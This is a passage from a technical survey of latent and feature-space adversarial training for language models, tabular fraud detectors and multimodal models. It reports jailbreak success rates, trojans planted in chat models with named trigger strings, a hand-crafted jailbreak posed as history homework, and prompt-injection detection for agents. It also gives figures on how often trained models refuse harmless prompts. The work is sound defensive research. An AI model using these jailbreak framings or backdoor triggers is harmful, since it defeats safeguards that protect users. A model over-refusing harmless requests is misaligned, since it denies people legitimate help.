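| Hidden layer, all weights trained | 2% (167) | 10% (66) | 14% (29) |
| Low-rank correction and reduced copy | 15% (140) | 26% (39) | 33% (20) |

CAT matched or beat R2D2 on all three models with much less computation, although R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training. The low-rank method used 29.6% fewer operations on average than ordinary hidden-layer training, but GCG attacks succeeded more often against every model trained with it. The saving was largest on Qwen-2.5-3B, at 41%, partly because the method perturbed layer 18 there instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward pass.

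Training Qwen-2.5-3B with this method also used less memory than CAT, peaking at 14.8 gigabytes instead of 51.2, and each step took about a third less time.

The correction has to cover enough of the text and enough directions. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the correction covered the last 20 word pieces but 61% when it covered only the last one, because information from the uncorrected pieces still reaches the classifier through attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the rank from 64 to 4 raised GCG's success rate from 15% to 94%. Random strings also fooled the low-rank version of Qwen-2.5-3B 38% of the time, compared with 3% for CAT.

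Short texts were a more general problem for training on perturbed features. In a password-checking task, inputs were 12 to 20 word pieces long and the GCG attack added ten more, so it changed a large part of what the model read. GCG succeeded 52% of the time against the low-rank method and 88% against hidden-layer training of all the weights, but only 4% against R2D2, which had trained on real altered text.

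## Does it help to perturb deeper layers of a language model?

Perturbing hidden layers along with the embeddings makes language models somewhat harder to attack, but the measured gain over perturbing the embeddings alone is small. In a test that perturbed one layer at a time, the middle layers worked best. But perturbations of the same radius can disturb one layer much more than another, so the test doesn't show whether depth itself helps.

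Perturbing deeper layers might help because training with perturbed embeddings is weak against reworded requests. Two requests can mean the same thing but share hardly any words, so their embeddings are far apart. If the model's later layers represent the shared meaning, the two requests should lie closer together there. A single small perturbation in those layers could then stand for many wordings that nobody has thought to test.

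Researchers call the method latent adversarial training (LAT). A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a vector for each word piece and passes it from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running total is the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_{\ell+1}$ for the next layer's computation, a perturbation $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ gives

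$$h_{\ell+1} = (h_\ell + \delta) + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell + \delta).$$

The perturbation changes what the next layer computes, and it also stays in the running total, so it reaches all later layers.

Perturbing deeper layers could help against trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data and sets off with a trigger, such as a rare keyword. A developer who searches the input has to guess the keyword. But the keyword works by changing the residual stream, so perturbing the stream directly might produce the same behaviour without the keyword, and training could then suppress the behaviour whatever the trigger is. Casper and colleagues base their work on this hypothesis, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same rationale. However, a search for perturbations that raise the loss may never find the trojan,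 because other perturbations may raise the loss more easily.

### Failures that nobody listed in advance

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. For each task, they planted eight trojans in a model and then fine-tuned it on clean data that contained no triggers. They compared adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer with random ones of the same size and with adversarial perturbations of the pixels or embeddings. For each method, they tried several perturbation radii, saved many checkpoints and plotted the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

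On ImageNet, LAT increased the area under this trade-off curve by 68% more than pixel perturbations did, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by a natural object, the advantage was only 1.5%. Most checkpoints trained on perturbed pixels were more vulnerable to the 18 attacks than the network was before this training.

The gains were much smaller for text. Perturbing deeper layers improved a classifier for descriptions of injuries by 1.1% more than perturbing embeddings did on adversarial texts written by people, and by 1.0% more on trojans.

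For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then fine-tuned it on desirable text alone. LAT removed trojans better than perturbing the embeddings did on one dataset and worse on the other, although the trojans were the same. LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations each made a trojan stronger in some runs.

The researchers perturbed fairly early layers of the language models, layer 3 of 24 in the classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama, which are both an eighth of the way up. They chose these layers by trying several and keeping those with high clean and robust performance. Training that perturbs embeddings has no layer to choose, so the extra tuning could account for part of an advantage as small as 1% for perturbing a deeper layer.

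### Aiming at a known behaviour

In the untargeted form of LAT, the search raises the loss on the correct answer in any way it can. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead search for perturbations that produce a particular unwanted answer $\tilde y$:

$$\min_{\delta} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

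Training then makes the model give the desired answer despite the perturbation. CAT uses the same kind of target at the embedding layer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions. They found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own $\ell_2$ limit, usually worked better than perturbing one.

**Jailbreaks.** Their comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat comes close to testing the effect of depth. All versions started from refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. One version also perturbed the embeddings, and another perturbed both the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The version that perturbed hidden layers was the most robust on average and scored higher on two of three measures of ordinary performance.

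But with perturbed embeddings alone, the success rates of six attacks were already between 0% and 4.3%, so perturbing the hidden layers as well could lower any of them by at most 4.3 points. The highest rate, for an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer, had a standard error of 2.1 points over three runs. The hidden layers were also perturbed in addition to the embeddings, not in place of them, so the benefit could come from a stronger attack during training rather than from depth.

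Both versions took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore took more than 700 times as many passes as either version, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many run in parallel.

On Llama-3-8B, adding perturbations to refusal training lowered the success rate of the PAIR attack from 14.3% to 3.3% and that of the GCG attack from 3.9% to 0.9%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The test did not include a version with perturbed embeddings alone. The researchers still found requests by hand that got past the model's refusals, such as a question about a weapon posed as history homework.

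Untargeted LAT matched targeted LAT under some attacks and did much worse under others. This fits the concern that an untargeted search can miss the behaviour that matters.

The strongest support for the abstraction argument comes from five models with trojans that made them answer harmfully. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The researchers knew roughly what the harmful behaviour was but didn't use the triggers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

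| Trigger in the prompt | Original | Preference training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |

LAT greatly weakened all five trojans, whereas preference training alone had little effect on most of them and made one slightly stronger. Since the comparison doesn't include perturbed embeddings, it shows that perturbing the model's features helps, but not whether those features need to come from deeper layers.

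**Unlearning.** A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing the knowledge behind it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget potentially dangerous biology, with and without LAT. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 37.4% without LAT and to 26.9% with it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then retrained both versions up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten text, and the scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. LAT slowed the recovery but did not remove most of the knowledge.

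### A typical run and its cost

The LAT runs in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* use a common configuration. For each batch, 16 PGD steps adjust perturbations at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, within an $\ell_2$ radius of 6. Four weight updates then train only small rank-64 matrices added to the model (LoRA), which saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of forward and backward passes. This cycle repeats 500 times.

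Each cycle takes 20 passes, 16 for the attack and 4 for the updates. Without the attack, the same updates would take 4. Over 500 cycles, that makes 10,000 passes instead of 2,000. Using the same perturbations for four updates keeps the average at 5 passes per update, compared with 17 if a new 16-step search ran before every update.

If the embedding layer is among those perturbed, skipping layers can't save any computation. In a 32-layer model, starting the perturbations at layer 8 would reduce a cycle to $4 + 16 \times 0.75 = 16$ passes, and perturbing only layer 16 would reduce it to 12.

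The results of this configuration varied widely between models. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of answers under 12 jailbreaks. Usefulness is the average of an MMLU score, an instruction-following score and a fluency rating. The last column shows a defence that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands.

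| Model | Original: safety / usefulness | LAT | Sparse-autoencoder defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

The sparse-autoencoder defence identifies features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model runs. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can adjust its strength later. The table shows the safest setting that lowered none of the three usefulness measures by more than ten points. On Llama-3.1-8B, stronger settings were nearly as safe as LAT and kept the model much more useful than LAT did. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LAT was both safer and more useful than the setting in the table. LAT had about twice as much training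 data, so the comparison is only approximate.

LAT reduced Llama's score for following instructions from 84.5 to 17.4 but Qwen's only from 80.2 to 76.5. This may be because the radius was fixed at 6, which could be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another.

### Training without harmful requests

Targeted LAT needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, and usually many ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. One standard setup uses 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) replace both sets with 66 statements from personality questionnaires.

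The statements describe undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", and the correct answer is always to disagree. PGD perturbs the embedding layer and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to make the model agree, and the weight updates restore the disagreement. Each cycle again has 16 attack steps and 4 updates. After 30 cycles, or 600 passes, Qwen3-8B had success rates close to zero for plain harmful requests and five jailbreak methods.

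Merzouk and colleagues also checked whether the model refused everything. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the original model refused 53%, the personality-trained model 66% and a model trained with standard LAT 99%. They had stopped the LAT training when the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks began to fall, but those scores did not show how often it refused such prompts.

The method protected Mistral-7B less completely. After eight cycles, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3%, but PAIR's fell only from 73% to 25%. Plain harmful requests still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%. The researchers used the settings tuned on Qwen3-8B and didn't try training Mistral for longer, so the method may be capable of better results.

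It isn't clear why personality statements help. Training on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers or unrelated traits could also bring attack success close to zero, but it damaged the model's general knowledge much more. Low attack success doesn't prove that the model has acquired better traits, because a badly damaged model also fails to give harmful answers. Among versions with an attack success rate of 5% or less, the one trained on undesirable traits kept at least 19% more of its score on a short knowledge test than any other.

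### Cheaper perturbations

A random perturbation needs no search at all. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, draw a random vector $\delta$ and rescale it to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the hidden vector $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h).$$

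The perturbation $\delta'$ always has the same Euclidean norm as $h$, because the two vectors have the same number of entries, mean and standard deviation. This removes the need to choose a radius for features of unknown scale, but a perturbation with 100% of the norm of $h$ is very large.

They first tried such perturbations at every layer of several models and collected 4,862 cases in which a perturbation turned a safe answer into a harmful one. They then trained each model for 20 steps to give its original safe answer while they perturbed the vulnerable layers. Finally, they averaged the trained weights with the original ones to limit the damage to the model's ordinary abilities. Each update takes about one pass, as in ordinary training. Strictly speaking, this isn't adversarial training, because the perturbations aren't optimized to raise the loss.

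The results varied a lot by model. At the most vulnerable layer, the share of test cases on which random perturbations succeeded fell from 36% to 13% after training for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures measure resistance to perturbed features, which doesn't imply resistance to altered text.

Gu and colleagues also report results on two other sets of harmful requests. On one set, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.8% to 15.7%, and on the other, Llama's barely changed, from 45.5% to 44.5%. They don't state whether they also perturbed the hidden layers in this test. Llama's starting rate suggests they did, because elsewhere in the paper the same model rarely answered harmful requests without a perturbation. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on the same answers without perturbations, so the training data could account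 for some of the improvement.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* provides better evidence about altered text. Its detector protects AI agents, programs that use tools on a person's behalf, from instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email. A single FGSM step perturbs the stored output of the detector's frozen text encoder, so the perturbed features come from the end of a deep network, not from its embedding layer.

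In the test, another language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the agent's responses to try to evade the detector. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of agent tasks, with more complex tasks in AgentDyn. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack, and the second is the attack's success rate. The percentages in the first column are the weight of the adversarial examples in the training loss.

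| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% / 52.5% | 46.7% / 35.1% |
| Detector, ordinary training | 57.6% / 8.0% | 36.7% / 8.6% |
| Same detector, lower threshold | 59.6% / 7.3% | 18.3% / 6.9% |
| Perturbed features, 1% | 49.4% / 4.2% | 24.7% / 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, 1% | 50.5% / 3.8% | 26.1% / 6.5% |
| Perturbed features, 10% | 44.0% / 1.9% | 6.7% / 2.4% |
| Paraphrases, 10% | 24.6% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.2% |

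Most of the protection comes from the detector. Training on perturbed features roughly halved the remaining attack success rate on AgentDojo, but lowered task completion by about eight points. The developers could also make the detector stricter by lowering the score at which it removes a sentence. On AgentDyn, this gave the same attack success rate as training on perturbed features, but with fewer tasks completed.

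At a weight of 1%, perturbed features worked almost as well as paraphrases, even though the perturbations needn't correspond to any real text. This is encouraging because rewording was the main weakness of embedding training. But labeling sentences, as this detector does, is easier than answering safely, as a chat model must, and the study didn't test perturbing the encoder's own embedding layer.

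### Is depth the reason?

The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Merzouk and colleagues, who perturbed one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time, with the same statements and radius. Attack success fell most when they perturbed a layer between 8 and 16, and much less when they perturbed only the embeddings or the final layers. They interpret this as evidence that the middle layers hold the relevant abstractions, but they give no figures for individual layers.

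Differences in scale could produce the same pattern. The residual stream usually grows with depth because each layer adds to it. Suppose its vectors have a length of 2 at the embedding layer, 20 in the middle and 200 near the output. A perturbation with a radius of 6 is then 300% of the vector length at the embedding layer, 30% in the middle and 3% near the output. It would destroy the embeddings and hardly affect the final layers, so perturbing the middle layers could work best even if depth itself made no difference.

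Using the same percentage at every layer would remove this difference but might introduce another, because a 30% change can affect the output much more at some layers than at others. A better test could set each layer's radius to cover the same set of paraphrases, train every model with the same data and number of passes, and then attack the trained models through text.

The tests by He and colleagues don't settle the question either. Perturbing a hidden layer protected their classifiers better than CAT did, but the hidden-layer method also updated far more weights.

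## Does it work on tabular data?

Few researchers have tested whether perturbing the hidden layers of a tabular network protects it against altered records, so the question is still open. Adversarial training can work when it perturbs the table entries or the embeddings of categories. In both cases, the hard part is finding changes that an attacker could really make.

### One payment record

Suppose a fraud detector has to classify an online card payment. Some of the figures below come from examples in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai.

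| Field | Value | What the fraudster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100 | choose another amount |
| Time | 14:05 | pay earlier or later |
| Card network | Visa | use another stolen card |
| Earlier payments with this card | four in the last 24 hours | nothing |
| Number of payments with this card in 24 hours | 5 | change it only through the time or the card |
| Card's spending in the last hour | $1,200 | change it only through the amount, time or card |

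The company computes the last two fields, called engineered features, from raw data. If the fraudster lowers the amount to $50, the hourly total has to fall to $1,150. A gradient step on the detector's inputs might raise the number of payments from 5 to 12 without changing any other field. To produce that record, the fraudster would have to move seven other payments into the 24-hour window, which would also change the totals for other cards or merchants.

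*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two requirements for a valid record, and a record can meet one without the other. It must be consistent, which rules out a person who dies before being born, and feasible, which means fields such as a patient's blood type keep their values.

### Equal changes, unequal attacks

Networks for tables usually receive numbers in units of their standard deviation and categories as one-hot vectors. As with words, any switch between categories, such as from Visa to Mastercard, has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. A radius of 0.5 rules out every change of category but allows the payment amount to move by half a standard deviation. A radius of 1.5 allows the switch, but also allows the amount to move by one and a half standard deviations. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold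 Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, identify this imbalance as a basic problem for norm-based attacks.

One partial remedy is to set a separate limit for each numeric column. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) lets each column's values change by up to a thirtieth of the column's range. If payments go up to $3,000, the amount can change by $100, and if the payment count goes up to 60, it can change by 2. But a single payment of $300,000 in the data would raise the limit on the amount to $10,000.

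Even a well-scaled distance doesn't measure how hard a change is to make, so Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and assigned each change a cost. The cost is 3 for disguising the internet connection, 4 for faking the location, up to 18 for shifting the time and up to 26 for altering the amount. It is 33 for a new card with otherwise identical attributes and 49 for an entirely different card. The perturbation radius becomes a budget for the total cost, so a budget of 30 rules out any change of card. The costs are only illustrative, and another company might set them quite differently.

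The cost of a change can also depend on the new value. Anyone can open a Gmail account, but some email providers accept no new users. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) give impossible changes, such as switching to one of these providers, an infinite cost.

For images, a small radius is also meant to keep the change invisible to people. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) note in *TabAttackBench* that this justification fails for tables, where anyone can read the altered value. Their measures include how many fields an attack changes and whether the result still fits the distribution of the data.

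### Changing raw fields and recomputing the rest

Melo and colleagues perturb only the raw fields and then update the engineered features, which they call attack propagation. Some updates are exact, like the hourly total above. They estimate the rest, because exact values would require going back through many other payments. For a merchant's monthly payment count, which one payment hardly affects, they look up the average value at the new time. For a single card's history, they train regression models to predict how the features change when the payment moves by anything from a minute to a week. They discard the features that these models predict badly, with no significant loss of accuracy.

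Training starts from an ordinary detector. In each round, a search tries to alter a sample of the fraudulent payments so that they look legitimate, and the detector then trains on the altered payments, still labelled as fraud. The search tries values for every field and keeps the most damaging change, much like the word-by-word search for text. It has to work without gradients because the detector consists of boosted decision trees. These have no hidden layers to perturb, but they are often the most accurate models for tables.

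The data included about 34 million online payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with roughly 250 engineered features. The score reflects how much fraud the detector catches while flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary detector's score by about 30%, and the strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented these losses but lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

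The test attacks made the same kinds of changes as the training attacks, so a fraudster with a different tactic might do better. Training also remained slow despite the estimates. Attacks that could shift the time of a payment took four times as long as those that couldn't, and the researchers tried only two budgets with them.

### A continuous space for mixed fields

Another response is to represent the whole record as a short vector of continuous numbers, where gradient steps make sense for every kind of field. Mathov and colleagues train a network $f$ to produce this vector, and a classifier on top of it to imitate the model under attack. Their attack still changes the record itself, but it uses the vector to compute gradients and a penalty, $\|f(x)-f(x^*)\|_2$, which keeps the altered record $x^*$ close to the original $x$ in the continuous space. Separate rules keep the unchangeable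 fields fixed.

He, Stevens and colleagues perturb the vector directly. They train a variational autoencoder to compress a record into 8 or 16 numbers and rebuild it. They then take up to 300 gradient steps to move the compressed record until its rebuilt version fools the classifier, with a penalty on the size of the move. This is the tabular equivalent of perturbing a generator's latent code, and it also saves no computation.

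The table compares this attack with PGD applied to the entries, using a small neural network as the target for both. An attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the altered record. An outlier is an altered record that lies unusually far from the training data in the autoencoder's compressed space.

| Dataset | Rows | PGD: success / outliers | Autoencoder: success / outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
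| Adult (income) | 30,162 | 95.8% / 78.2% | 51.0% / 16.5% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 96.8% / 100% | 98.0% / 17.8% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 89.5% / 21.3% | 9.4% / 0.0% |
| Electricity prices | 45,312 | 62.6% / 0.0% | 80.2% / 3.0% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 10,992 | 85.4% / 0.5% | 90.8% / 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 95.0% / 100% | 88.7% / 36.1% |

PGD used a radius of 0.5 on every table, but its outlier rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so the same radius can be a mild attack on one table and an unrealistic one on another. The autoencoder's records usually looked more typical, but the comparison favours it because the outlier test uses the same space in which the autoencoder attack keeps its changes small. The test may also be too lenient because, as printed, it compares a distance with the cut-off for a squared distance, which for 16 dimensions sets the limit at 26.3 instead of 5.1.

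A typical record can still be impossible, because the decoder is not required to keep an hourly total equal to the sum of its payments. The decoder can also change fields before any attack begins. On the German credit data, the autoencoder rebuilt only 73.9% of the categorical entries correctly, so almost three of each applicant's 11 categorical fields come out wrong on average. He, Stevens and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset. On the Adult data the figure was 98.6%, but no rule prevents a successful attack there from changing fixed fields, and the average attack altered 4.7 of the 12 columns.

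Both studies only attack models. Neither trains a model on the perturbations, so they don't show whether such training would protect it.

### Embeddings and hidden layers

Kireev and colleagues come closer to the feature-space training that works for text. Their network represents each category by an embedding, and they let the perturbation blend categories during training. A card might be 70% Visa and 30% Mastercard, which gives the embedding

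$$0.7\,v_{\text{Visa}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{Mastercard}}.$$

For a single field, let $x_j$ be 1 for the true category and 0 for the others, and let $w_j$ be the cost of changing to category $j$. The perturbed weights $\tilde x_j$ have to satisfy

$$\tilde x_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde x_j = 1, \qquad \sum_j w_j\,|\tilde x_j - x_j| \le \epsilon.$$

When several fields change, their total cost may not exceed the budget $\epsilon$. If a switch to Mastercard costs 10 and the budget is 3, the blend above just fits the budget, but the complete switch exceeds it. After each gradient step, the method alternates between two projections, one that restores proper blends and one that brings the total cost back within the budget. Kireev and colleagues sort numbers into bins first, so the same method handles them.

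This set of perturbations contains every real change within the budget, because each such change is a blend with all its weight on one category. The covering condition therefore holds by construction for attacks within the budget. This is an advantage over a small ball around a word's embedding, which usually contains no other word. But the set ignores rules that connect columns, so it includes many impossible records.

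Blending takes much less computation than searching through real categories, which Kireev and colleagues do for testing. That search takes 1 to 10 seconds per record, so one epoch over 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days if the searches ran one after another. As with words, the saving comes from making the categories continuous rather than from skipping layers.

They report better robustness than earlier methods under the same kind of budget. They also pass the trained embeddings to boosted trees, so a model without hidden layers gets some benefit from feature-space training. Ordinary adversarial training produced poor embeddings for this purpose, because much of the robustness can come from the layers above the embeddings, which the trees don't receive. The method therefore trains the embeddings on perturbed records and the upper layers on clean ones.

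Few studies have directly tested perturbing deeper layers. The abalone experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues used a fixed kernel instead of a trained network. LeMDA, a method for data that combine images, text and tables, perturbs hidden features to improve ordinary accuracy. Neither shows whether perturbing the hidden layers of a tabular network protects it against altered records that are still valid.

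Skipping layers would also save little time in absolute terms, because tabular networks are small. One network that Ben-Tov and colleagues attack has five hidden layers of 128 units. If an encoded record has 100 numbers, a forward pass takes about 79,000 multiplications, less than a hundredth of what the digit classifier needs. Perturbing the third hidden layer would leave 42% of that work in the head and cut seven-step training from 8 passes to 3.9. But realistic attacks spend most of their time finding valid records. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 0.002 seconds for a PGD attack on a malware detector's inputs and 45.3 seconds for an attack that modifies the malware itself. Perturbing hidden features could avoid that search only by no longer requiring that a real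 record exists.

### What if no record matches the perturbation?

CaFA shows how much work it takes to keep that requirement. It attacks a model's input vector, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call the feature space, in three stages:

1. A database algorithm looks through the training records for combinations of values that almost never occur. In the phishing data, for example, a web page can't have 100% empty links and 20% external ones.
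2. A version of PGD takes up to 100 steps, each scaled to the range of the field. After every step it rounds whole numbers and picks a single category for each categorical field. An optional extension repeats the attack while freezing the least useful fields, so that fewer entries change.
3. A logic solver adjusts as few fields as it can, and at most half of them, until the record satisfies the rules.

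On phishing data, with an older type of rule, only 3.3% of the records from ordinary PGD both obeyed the rules and fooled the model. Adapting PGD to the types and scales of the fields raised this to 77.7%, and running the solver afterwards raised it to 87.6%, so most of the improvement came from the adaptation.

However, rules learned from data are imperfect. On a bank's marketing data, the chosen set of 5,000 rules rejected 11.7% of genuine records and caught only 75.1% of those the researchers had corrupted. The researchers also tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages according to CaFA's instructions. About 55% of the pages could evade the detector, but using the learned rules worked no better than simply changing as few fields as possible.

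An impossible record found by an attack is a false alarm, because no one can submit it. Training on one may still be useful, since the covering condition requires only that the perturbations include every valid attack. But the search always picks the most damaging perturbation. If that is an impossible record, the model may learn to ignore a reliable column, or it may never train on the weaker changes that a real attacker would use.

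Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this by training models on unrealistic examples and attacking them with realistic ones. The unrealistic examples effectively protected models that use network traffic to detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They brought little or no benefit for text and malware, even when the researchers generated more of them. The outcome depended on whether the unrealistic attacks moved examples in the same direction as the realistic ones, and about as far. In the malware data, the unrealistic attacks moved examples in different directions and over much shorter distances.

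These unrealistic examples were altered inputs, but the same reasoning applies to altered hidden features. A hidden perturbation can protect a fraud detector even if no payment would produce the perturbed features, provided it shifts them in directions that real frauds can too. The usual search for hidden perturbations does not ensure this.

Enforcing strict validity may be too slow for training. Ben-Tov and colleagues warn that running CaFA on every batch could be infeasible, and suggest speeding up or relaxing the solver stage. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) trains on approximate attacks with looser constraints, because its full attacks need thousands of model runs per example.

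### Foundation models for tables

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are a newer kind of model that makes predictions for a table without training on it. They are transformers pretrained on many artificial tables, and they predict a new row's label from labelled rows that the user supplies as context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) examines how easily altered rows fool these models and compares two defences.

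They used three datasets, with up to 10,000 context rows each. LCLD contains loan applications (28 columns, 9 rules), URL contains web addresses (63 columns, 14 rules), and WIDS contains intensive-care patients (186 columns, 31 rules). The two attacks, CAPGD and CAA, come from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). CAPGD is a form of PGD that penalises broken rules and repairs the record after each step. CAA runs CAPGD first and then a slower evolutionary search.

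The first defence, adversarial fine-tuning, updates the model's weights. In each round it sets aside some of the labelled rows, attacks them while the rest serve as context, and trains the model to label the altered rows correctly. The second, adversarial in-context learning, keeps the weights fixed and changes the context, attacking a fifth of the rows at a time and putting the altered rows back with their correct labels. Later attacks on the same rows start from the clean versions, so the changes don't accumulate beyond the radius.

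Both defences used a radius of 0.3, and the test attacks used 0.5. The table shows accuracy under CAA on rows of the positive class, whose label the attacker wants to change.

| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning with CAPGD | 12.8% | 31.8% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning with CAA | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Context with CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
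| Context with CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, none | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning with CAPGD | 4.3% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning with CAA | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| Context with CAPGD | 20.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| Context with CAA | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Fine-tuning helped a little in some cases and did harm in others. With CAPGD, it made TabICL easier to fool on all three datasets. Changing the context with CAA gave much better results everywhere. For TabPFNv2 on URL, however, the context defence with CAPGD scored 25.9%, about six points below fine-tuning with the same attack, although Djilani and colleagues write that the context defence beat fine-tuning in all cases.

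On LCLD and URL, the context defence helped far more against CAA when it was trained with CAA than with the weaker CAPGD. Training with CAPGD raised TabPFNv2's accuracy on LCLD's loan applications from 22.4% to 42.0% under CAPGD, but only from 9.0% to 14.7% under CAA. Training with CAA instead raised its accuracy under CAPGD even more, to 49.3%. The choice of training attack mattered less on WIDS, where training with CAPGD raised TabICL's accuracy under CAA from 30.5% to 50.3%.

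A longer search might lower the scores. The tests in the table used 100 rounds of evolutionary search, and the undefended models' accuracy on URL more than halved when the search went from 50 to 200 rounds.

Little of the improvement in accuracy on the positive class came from models simply classifying more rows as positive, since overall performance on clean data hardly changed. The largest drop was for TabICL on WIDS, where the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 32.2% to 29.4%.

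Djilani and colleagues suggest that the context defence works better because these models rely more on their context than on their weights when given a new table. But they fine-tuned the weights for at most 20 epochs with a very low learning rate, and other settings might have worked better. Conventional tabular networks do benefit from adversarial training of their weights. TabTransformer, a smaller network trained on each table separately, reached 69.9% under CAA on LCLD and 65.2% on WIDS, well above either foundation model with altered context. Results for such networks varied, though, and TabNet ended up with 0% on LCLD even without an attack.

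Both defences perturb the entries of a table, so they are input-space methods, and each must repeat a constrained search every epoch. Perturbing the hidden vectors of the context rows would avoid that search, but Djilani and colleagues didn't try it.

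## Can one feature-space method serve images, text and tables together?

A model that predicts how quickly a rescue animal will find a home may use a photograph, a written description and a table row with the animal's age and breed. Attacks on the raw data have to treat these three modalities, or types of data, differently. But an encoder turns each of them into a vector, and a gradient step can change any vector, so perturbing features seems applicable to all three.

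"Universal" can mean that the same algorithm runs on every modality, that the same settings work on all of them, or that robustness gained on one carries over to another. The same algorithm runs almost everywhere, but the settings only partly transfer. The best evidence that robustness carries over comes from language models trained on text embeddings, which also became harder to attack through images.

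### One algorithm for every modality

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, used the same procedure for images and text. Their method, VILLA, trains models for tasks such as answering questions about pictures. A fixed object detector turns the picture into vectors for its regions, an embedding layer turns the question into word vectors, and a transformer processes both. VILLA takes PGD steps on one set of vectors at a time, leaving the other clean. The training loss is the sum of the ordinary loss, the loss on the perturbed vectors and a penalty for any difference between the clean and perturbed outputs.

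Gan and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary data and did not test attacks. Their method raised accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures from 72.70% to 73.59%. Perturbing only the pictures or only the words gave 73.50% in each case. The penalty on differing outputs contributed much of the improvement. When they used adversarial training only for fine-tuning, accuracy was 72.82% without the penalty and 73.29% with it.

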